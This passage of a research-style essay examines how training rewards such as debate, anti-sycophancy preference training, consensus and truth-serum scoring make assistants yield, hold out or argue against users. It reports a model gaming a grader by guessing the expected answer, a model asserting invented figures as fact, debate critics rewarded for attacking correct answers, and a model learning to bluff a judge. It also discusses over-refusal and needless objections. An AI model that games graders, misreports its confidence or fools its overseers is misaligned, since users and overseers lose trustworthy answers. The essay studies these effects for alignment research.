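| Plain error held with confidence | Any subject the model knows badly | Ask a neutral question first and see whether the mistake is already there |
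| Safety training | Health, law, politics and similar subjects | Ask a similar question about something harmless |
| A reward for winning | After the model has taken a side, above all with a listener who cannot check | Test the same model before and after that training |

Training against sycophancy could overshoot, teaching an assistant to treat a user's confidence as a reason for doubt. Developers had a strong reason to train against sycophancy after April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users. OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releasing models.

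Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured something close to this. They asked six models debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark leaning one way or the other. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

S = log₁₀ [P(yes, when the user leans towards yes) / P(yes, when the user leans towards no)].

A positive score means the model follows the user, and zero means the user's leaning makes no difference. Five of the models averaged above zero on these questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero, and −0.35 when the user sounded certain. That corresponds to saying yes less than half as often when the user was sure the answer was yes as when the user was sure it was no.

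Telling a model "Do not be sycophantic" was an unreliable remedy. It made Llama 4 Scout agree more, while Haiku, which already tended to side against the user, did so even more. Bhalla and Gligorić say Claude Opus 4.6 also overcorrected, but its score fell towards zero without crossing it, so it became less agreeable rather than contrary. Some users add similar instructions to their own settings and may be surprised by the result.

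This is the clearest measurement of contrariness in a deployed assistant, but it is narrow. The models could answer with only one word, and the questions have no settled answer, so a model that disagreed wasn't contradicting a correct statement. Some of Haiku's lowest scores came from negative questions like "Isn't it certainly so?", where a bare "no" is hard to interpret. The experiment also doesn't show what in Haiku's training produced the effect.

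**Outdated knowledge** is a good explanation for Gemini's first reply to Karpathy and for disputes about anything that changed after a model's training data ended. It cannot explain objections to facts that were already settled and well known by then.

**Confident error.** A model may state a guess as flatly as a fact. In an example Anthropic gives from the training of Sonnet 5, a user asked for the total cost of three water heaters from particular catalogues and wanted only the dollar figure. The model could not open the catalogues. In its private reasoning it went back and forth between several totals and called the exercise speculation, then answered "$8,400.00". If the user later replied with the real prices, the model's earlier answer would make this look like a dispute over an established number.

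In another case, the model answered 300 without properly deriving it because it guessed that the grader expected that answer, reasoning that this was "the SAFEST bet." It had no opponent and nobody to persuade. Ordinary graded exercises can therefore teach a model to assert things it has no grounds for, and such an assertion may later look like the start of an argument.

**Safety training.** Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests and to add warnings, and an assistant that does this too readily could object to harmless remarks. If so, needless objections and needless refusals should tend to rise and fall together. Sonnet 5 did not quite follow this pattern. Its rate of excessive refusal stayed close to that of Sonnet 4.6, while dismissive replies rose slightly. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, has one of the lowest rates of refusing benign requests among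 recent models. If its users still complained of needless objections, excessive caution would be a less likely cause, though a model can stop refusing and still lecture. Safety training is also a poor explanation for an argument about a film's release date.

**A reward for winning.** If training rewarded winning arguments, an assistant with habits like those of Bob, the debate critic, or the Old Bailey prosecutor should do more than contradict users. It should produce new arguments for a position after good evidence has turned against it, and do so more with people who can't check them. The studies of user rebuttals recorded whether models changed their answers, not whether they made up support for the answers they kept. Bing's and Gemini's accusations against their users resemble this behavior, but two famous transcripts can't show how common it is or what caused it.

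Several causes may act in the same conversation. For example, a model could make a wrong claim because its knowledge is outdated, then stick to it because it was trained against sycophancy.

### What developers disclose about rewards

The explanation from winning also requires that the assistant's training rewarded winning arguments, and public documents don't settle whether it did. Anthropic writes in the Sonnet 5 card that the model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to match the values in its published constitution, and that paid workers help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. This confirms the use of preference ratings. The card's account of training doesn't mention debate or persuasion rewards, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence that they weren't used.

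OpenAI has described the mix of rewards used to train ChatGPT in general terms. Google DeepMind has published its debate experiments as research, which doesn't establish whether it uses debate to train its products.

Companies certainly use preference ratings to build assistants, but raters who hold a belief tend to reward agreement with it. Rewards for winning debates and for persuasion favour refusing to concede most directly, but there is no public evidence that either is used to train a general assistant. The fourth premise is therefore well supported for preference ratings, which have the weakest link to combativeness, and unsupported for the other two rewards.

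### How training against yielding can produce stubbornness

Training against sycophancy could produce much of the behavior people would expect from a reward for winning. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both unsupported yielding and rational updating in four small open models. They tested yielding by having a simulated user respond to a correct answer by naming a wrong one and asking whether the model was sure. To test updating, they gave a model that had answered wrongly a note containing evidence for the right answer.

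Before further training, three of the models yielded to 50 to 74 per cent of the bare objections, and Qwen3-8B yielded to 17 per cent. The models updated on 54 to 64 per cent of the reference notes. Every model updated less when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion, and Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 54 to 40 per cent. A reference note is usually more reliable than a stranger's opinion, so this difference need not indicate stubbornness towards users.

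The team then trained the models by direct preference optimisation on pairs in which the preferred reply kept a correct answer under pressure. For Llama 3.1 on a fact-checking task, yielding to pressure fell by 32.9 percentage points. But updating on evidence fell even more, by 53.7 points when the evidence came in a note and by 48.9 when it came as the user's own claim.

The trade-off did not always appear. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training cut the model's yielding by 41.9 points and improved its updating by about 10. Across the four models and four tasks, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in nine of those 12, though some of the nine involve losses of only a few points. The other four cases were all Qwen3, which had yielded little to begin with and yielded more on every task after the training.

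Suppose that, before training against yielding, a model yields to 60 in 100 bare objections to its correct answers and updates on 80 in 100 pieces of good evidence against its wrong ones. In a bad case, the training would reduce the first figure to 15 but also reduce the second to 40.

| Out of 100 disputes of each kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up to a bare objection | 60 | 15 |
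| Valid corrections accepted | 80 | 40 |
| Valid corrections missed | 20 | 60 |

A test made up only of bare objections would show a large improvement, because the model gives in to them a quarter as often as before. But it now fails to accept three times as many valid corrections. Its total mistakes fell only from 80 to 75, so it is hardly more reliable, and its typical mistake is now holding out instead of giving in.

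Whether the training helps depends on who disputes the assistant's answers. If nine disputes in ten are bare objections to right answers, mistakes fall from 56 to about 20 in 100, a clear improvement. If nine in ten involve good evidence against wrong answers, mistakes rise from 24 to about 56. The two versions make the same number of mistakes when about 47 per cent of disputes are bare objections. A developer could truthfully report that the average conversation had improved while people who check things, like the woman with the foil, found the assistant much worse.

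Nothing in the training rewarded the assistant for beating her, though it would look to her as if it wants to win when she brings evidence and it repeats that the water is coming from outside. In every training pair of this kind, the answer worth keeping was correct, so "keep your answer" and "keep your answer if it is right" earned the same preference. The model may have learned the first rule, which is simpler and doesn't involve defeating or convincing anyone.

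The difference should show in how the model handles the evidence. A model that has learned only to keep its answer can ignore the foil result, or acknowledge it politely and restate its conclusion. A model rewarded for changing beliefs earns nothing by repeating itself to someone who remains unconvinced. It could earn reward by claiming that she taped the foil badly or by inventing a survey of local groundwater, depending on which she seems more likely to believe. Both models might read the foil result correctly if it were presented as a stranger's problem, so that test would not distinguish them. Researchers would have to read the arguments as well as count the changed answers.

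Ma and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because yielding and updating use some of the same parts of the model. Between 32 and 45 of the 50 units most involved in each behaviour were the same on one task, and the shifts in internal activity for the two behaviours pointed in similar directions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the team measured each shift by comparing a conversation that had a follow-up message with one that didn't, so part of the similarity may reflect the presence of a second message. Lee abandoned a related measurement of direction after finding that shuffled labels gave equally high similarity.

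Lee also found signs that the link between yielding and self-correction depends on how much the model can write. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, activation steering cut its yielding from 6.1 per cent to zero but also cut its self-correction from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. In a different test, a signal learned only from cases of self-correction helped predict yielding when replies were cut short, but not when the model could finish its reasoning. The trade-off may therefore be smaller in assistants that reason before they answer. However, Lee did not train any models to resist pressure, and the challenge in these tests included no evidence, so the tests could not show whether a model would wrongly reject evidence.

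## Rewards that make conceding and informing pay

Bob, the critic in the Google DeepMind mathematics debates, was rewarded for beating Alice, so he had no incentive to confirm a correct solution. A developer could instead reward him for being right. Suppose, as before, that Bob gives Alice's solution a 90 per cent chance of being correct, but now earns 1 point if his stance matches the truth and nothing if it doesn't. Agreeing earns him 0.9 points on average and objecting earns 0.1, whereas under the debate reward objecting earned ten times as much as conceding.

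This rule treats a critic who is 55 per cent sure the same as one who is 95 per cent sure, since both do best by simply agreeing. To reward partial concessions as well, the developer can ask for a probability q that the solution is right and use the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

reward = 1 − (q − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If Bob's real confidence is p, his average reward is 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so he does best by reporting his real confidence. Small exaggerations cost him very little, though. At 90 per cent confidence, an honest report earns 0.91 and a claim of complete certainty earns 0.90. If the same training also used a reward model that favours confident wording, even a slight preference could outweigh that difference.

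### When a judge stands in for the truth

Many questions have no answer key, so the formula has to use a judge's verdict in place of the truth. The table shows Bob's average reward under three judges, whose rates are invented. The first, a careful judge, upholds 80 per cent of sound objections and 13 per cent of groundless ones. When Bob agrees with Alice, this judge accepts 95 per cent of right solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The second judge differs from the careful judge only in upholding nearly every objection (98 per cent of sound ones and 95 per cent of groundless ones). The third differs from the careful judge only in accepting nearly every solution that Bob endorses (98 per cent of right ones and 95 per cent of wrong ones).

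| Bob's stance must match | 90% sure it is right: agree / object | 90% sure it is wrong: agree / object |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| A careful judge | 0.90 / 0.20 | 0.46 / 0.73 |
| A judge swayed by objections | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.46 / 0.98 |
| A judge swayed by agreement | 0.98 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.73 |

With the careful judge, Bob earns the most reward by being honest in both cases. With the second judge, he does best by objecting to everything, which is the old problem again. With the third, he does best by approving everything, so he becomes sycophantic instead of stubborn. Rewarding accuracy therefore works only if the judge is hard to sway in either direction.

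Real judges sometimes reject correct programs and accept faulty ones. In one transcript from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, both debaters rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge overruled them because of a bug it had invented, which a line in the program already prevented. In another, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero, and the judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero separately. Rewards based on these verdicts would have penalised both critics for being honest, the first for conceding and the second for objecting.

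Answer keys can be wrong too. The same researchers reviewed 1,140 tasks in a widely used set of programming problems and flagged at least one fault in 57 per cent of them. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, the correct output has ten entries, but the test required nine. A critic scored by that test would be rewarded for attacking a correct program.

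### Critics that may agree

One simple change is to allow draws. Kenton and colleagues tried this in some preliminary experiments and found that it did no better than training Alice with a judge alone. They also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, to find out whether he had abilities that ordinary debate training left unused. This reward requires a true label for every solution, and a developer with those labels could train Alice on them directly. It would be more useful if a critic trained this way on mathematics stayed honest in fields without answer keys.

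*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lets the critic choose whether to agree with the proposed solution. The critic reads the solution and declares its position before either side argues. Both sides can win, so a critic who endorses a correct solution shares the proposer's success, and one who disputes it loses if the judge gets the verdict right.

Unlike Bob after his training, the critics in these debates mostly erred by agreeing too readily when given the choice. Across five pairings of debater and judge, they disputed between 1 and 16 per cent of the correct solutions but endorsed between 22 and 53 per cent of the wrong ones. However, nobody trained these critics on the outcome. Bob also conceded often before training, so the critics' low rate of false objections doesn't show that the rate would stay low under training with this reward.

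The rules also forbade changing sides once the debate had begun. In a visual puzzle, one critic worked out the right answer, then misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called the solution illegal. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its claim. Another critic skipped a step when tracing a correct program and restated the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. Although neither critic was allowed to concede outright, both could have stopped repeating the error.

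Later turns hardly affected the verdicts. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the critic's first statement. A developer who wants only a better verdict could therefore stop after the critic's first statement, before any debater has a position to defend. But this would not teach an assistant how to respond to a user's second message.

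### Learning to resist and to accept

The models that Ma and colleagues trained to keep correct answers often became worse at accepting good evidence. Two years earlier, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had tried to avoid this problem by training on both situations. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, they generated several replies, with persuaders arguing from logic, emotion or claimed expertise, and listeners following instructions to be either accepting or resistant. This produced a branching tree of possible conversations, in which

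score of a reply = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of the replies directly below it.

One question asked who is the only singer to have recorded three James Bond themes. The correct answer is Shirley Bassey. If one model suggests Paul McCartney and the other insists on Bassey, the second model's reply earns 1 point for being correct, for a total of 3 if two correct answers follow from it. If the second model had started with McCartney, switching to Bassey would have scored well for the same reason.

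The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, with the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. Examples of resisting outnumbered examples of accepting, so they discarded some of the resisting examples to balance the two.

After this training, Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation 38.1 percentage points less often and stopped changing its answer when a user merely asked whether it was sure. On an even mix of good and bad persuasion, the average accuracy of three models rose from 48.9 to 63.9 per cent. Models trained only to resist persuasion also did well against misinformation, but on the mixed test they resisted right answers as well as wrong ones. These results suggest that the choice of training examples can cause much of the stubbornness that models learn when trained not to yield, and that developers can correct it.

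Balanced training also helped models work together. Before it, when a strong model and a weaker one discussed a question, which one spoke first could change their accuracy by 8.7 points. Balanced training largely removed this effect and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7 to 74.2 per cent.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that whether a trained model switched answers depended on the probabilities it already assigned to the two answers, not on how confident the other speaker sounded. This works when the model can recognise the right answer once someone mentions it. It may not help a model that puts the year at 2024 and assigns almost no probability to 2025. The case of the woman with the damp wall presents a similar difficulty, because her foil result is new information, whereas the trivia dialogues mostly test whether the model recognises a fact.

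The score also depends only on whether answers are right. A reply that persuades someone the answer is Shirley Bassey by falsely claiming a career in the music business scores as well as one that names the three films. The training therefore rewards conceding to the truth but does not penalise dishonest arguments for a true conclusion.

### Rewarding consensus

Another group of methods removes the contest and rewards models for agreeing. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. In the simplest version of the training, the reward is

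1 if an answer matches the majority after the discussion, and 0 otherwise.

The training never uses correct answers. An outnumbered copy does best by joining the others, whether or not they are right, so one could reasonably call this a reward for conformity.

The models nevertheless gave correct answers more often. In the version that used pairs of majority and minority reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy after discussion rose from 32.8 to 59.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy when working alone, with no majority to follow, doubled from 22.9 to 46.0 per cent, so it must have learned something besides giving in to the other copies. The gains varied a good deal, though. Phi-4B working alone did not improve on the same problems with this version, and a smaller Llama model became worse at school arithmetic with the simplest reward.

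Training on majorities can improve a model that is usually wrong because wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to differ. If 30 per cent of a model's attempts give the right number and the other 70 per cent scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the right number is still the most common. A yes-or-no question leaves no room for such scattering. If each of three independent copies is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

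p²(3 − 2p).

If three copies each have an independent probability p of being right, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time at p = 0.6, but only 35 per cent at p = 0.4. If most copies wrongly blame groundwater for a damp wall, a consensus reward would make them repeat that mistake more consistently. The accuracy figures also do not show how often a lone copy with the right answer kept it after the others disagreed, which is when learning and conformity would lead to different replies.

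Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, encouraged models to agree through instructions rather than training. They chose 620 difficult questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. In ordinary debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the collaborative version, the two looked for the crux (the premise or step behind their disagreement), and at every turn each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

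With this method, the judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after debate and 19.6 per cent without help. But the more accurate model in each pair had been right 64.6 per cent of the time before any discussion, so trusting that model would have been slightly more accurate. The judge contributed very little, since it adopted the consensus in 605 of the 607 cases where the two models agreed.

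It was not always a good sign when the models changed their answers. Jiang and colleagues reported how often each model kept or changed right and wrong answers, and dividing those shares gives its rate of switching per turn.

| Model | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

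GPT-4o was almost exactly as likely to drop a right answer as a wrong one, so its concessions did not indicate who was right. Kimi K2 distinguished most clearly between right and wrong answers, and the pair that included it reached 67.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.5 per cent for GPT-4o and Claude. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on the wrong answer. The judges were then right only about 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent when they read each model's case separately. Any reward for agreement would have to depend on the agreed answer being true, or models could learn to stop arguing as soon as possible.

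### Paying for surprisingly common answers

A method from economics tries to reward honesty without an answer key or a judge. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people a question and also asks how they expect others to answer. It pays extra for an answer that turns out more common than people predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied it to true-or-false questions that came with a user's opinion. The model wrote 64 replies to each question, each giving an answer and a prediction. The reward for a reply was

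ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share) + a score for an accurate prediction.

Suppose a user says a statement is true, 48 of the 64 replies say it is false, and every reply predicted that 60 per cent would say false. The actual share is 75 per cent, so the 48 replies that say false earn ln(0.75/0.60), or about 0.22. The 16 that agree with the user earn ln(0.25/0.40), or about −0.47. The second part of the reward is the same for all 64 because their predictions were identical. Replies that agree with the user therefore become less likely, although the calculation does not use the correct answer.

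The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions and in a large enough group, following the user earns less on average than giving an honest answer. They did not prove that training will make the model less sycophantic. A group that always reports the opposite of its beliefs would also earn the same reward as one that always reports its beliefs, though in practice models start out much closer to reporting their beliefs.

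The main experiment used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 100 test questions. After training, the share of answers that changed when the user's opinion was present fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The table compares these results with those from other rewards for the same model, in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers that changed | Accuracy with the user's opinion |
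|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19.0 | +13.0 |
| Prediction score alone | −13.6 | +11.0 |
| Answer score alone | +24.5 | −29.0 |
| Robust variant for small groups | +11.3 | −13.0 |
| Correct labels | −18.0 | +17.0 |

Without the prediction score, the model did much worse because it eventually gave the same answer to everything. The robust variant also increased sycophancy, despite offering a firmer theoretical guarantee for small groups. Training on the prediction score alone succeeded, which is puzzling because that score does not depend on which answer the model gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt, which promised a reward for surprisingly common answers, may itself have discouraged agreement.

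The full method did not work equally well in the four other models. With an ordinary prompt, three of them changed their answers slightly more often after training (by 0.7 points in Llama 3.2, 2.0 in Qwen3 and 3.0 in Gemma 3). None of these increases was statistically significant, and each model had only one training run. The fourth, Phi-3, improved, but the researchers had to choose a version by hand because the automatic rule picked one that gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion.

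Training on examples with known answers reduced the changes in SmolLM3 from 24 to 1 per cent and used about one eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is therefore attractive mainly where nobody has reliable answers. Even there, it rewards the answers the model already tends to give, including wrong ones.

The test also counts any change of answer as sycophancy, even a change from wrong to right. In one of the longer tests, a model scores well if it keeps repeating its first answer to a debatable question while the user disagrees. The rise in accuracy shows that SmolLM3 did not just become more rigid. But nobody in the experiment offered evidence like the foil, so a model could pass these tests and still refuse to concede to someone who had proved it wrong.

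### What developers ask for in writing

Developers have published fairly detailed accounts of how they want their models to disagree. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should be honest without flattering users and must not steer them towards a hidden agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts. It should point out mistakes without being pushy and then respect the user's decision. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should have calibrated confidence, persuade only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions.

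An assistant that followed these standards would disagree in order to inform. It would not invent confessions or keep quiet about a witness who helped the defence, as the Old Bailey prosecutor did. It would tell the woman with the damp wall that her foil result points to condensation, mention any remaining doubt and leave her to decide about the dryer.

A written standard doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Bob learned from his reward to attack correct solutions, even though his instructions told him to confirm them. The documents can do more than those instructions did, because developers can also use them to write training examples and to score replies. But the scores have to measure the right behavior. A reward for changing beliefs doesn't reward respect for a user's decision, even if a document clearly calls for it. The penalty that Wei and colleagues added to the prosecutor's reward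 worked better than written rules alone, but it didn't cover omissions.

A developer could check for such gaps before training. For each kind of disagreement in the document, it could write one reply that concedes properly and one that holds out, then score both with the actual reward. If holding out scores higher when the user has good evidence, more instructions are unlikely to fix the problem.

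### Keeping the adversary out of the assistant

Giving up adversarial training altogether would also have a drawback, because without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Even an argumentative critic kept Alice's answers more accurate. One compromise is to train the critic as a separate model, so that its habits can't reach the assistant through shared weights, and never let users talk to it.

A separate critic doesn't have to earn its reward by winning, either. In *MADA-RL* (2026), separate critic models read the answers of several other models, called generators, and then answer the question themselves. The main part of their training signal is

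2 × (critic's correctness − generators' average accuracy),

where correctness is 1 or 0. If only a quarter of the generators are right, a correct critic receives +1.5 and a wrong one −0.5. If all the generators are right, a critic who agrees with them receives 0 and one who contradicts them receives −2. Agreement earns nothing extra in that case, but it is clearly better than a false objection. As with the first scoring rule, this requires correct answers for training.

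*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to writing tasks that have no single right answer. The critic earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the writing model follows the advice, and the revision improves that aspect of the text. Inventing a fault should therefore earn nothing. But on this description, the critic also earns nothing for honestly reporting that a draft has no weaknesses, so it may learn to keep looking for something to say. The reward also depends on a person or model that can recognise a real weakness.

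Extra critics add expense as well as memory use. In a pairing of Claude Opus models from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judging an existing answer cost about $0.43 per puzzle. Adding one statement from a critic raised the cost to $0.76, and a full debate cost $1.55. The benefit may also shrink as judges improve. When the researchers replaced a Qwen judge with one as large as the critic, the advantage of debate over one-sided argument on programming problems fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. A developer with a strong judge might reasonably decide that a separate critic isn't worth the expense.

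Separation also leaves the assistant's own reward unchanged. Alice still earns points for convincing the judge, so she can still learn to bluff when the critic fails to catch her. If she has a turn to reply, she also practices defending her answer against objections, which is closer to what an assistant does when a user disagrees. Removing the reply would avoid this, but it would also lose the accuracy that the extra turn added when the judge was weak.

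A cheaper option is to use one model and confine its advocacy to clearly marked roles, such as a debate prompt or a user's request for a devil's advocate. This is compatible with Anthropic's constitution, which does not count arguing a side at a user's request as lying. Users can also practice debating with the model to prepare for a negotiation or test a business plan, which they could not do with a separate critic hidden from them.

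The experiments on conditional misalignment and persuasive essays suggest that a model may not keep the role within its marked limits. If a developer uses marked roles anyway, the training prompts should openly ask for advocacy instead of calling the critic an honest broker. The same training should also include disputes outside the role in which the model gets more reward for conceding to good evidence. Separate weights avoid this problem, so they seem the safer choice for developers with the resources to use them.
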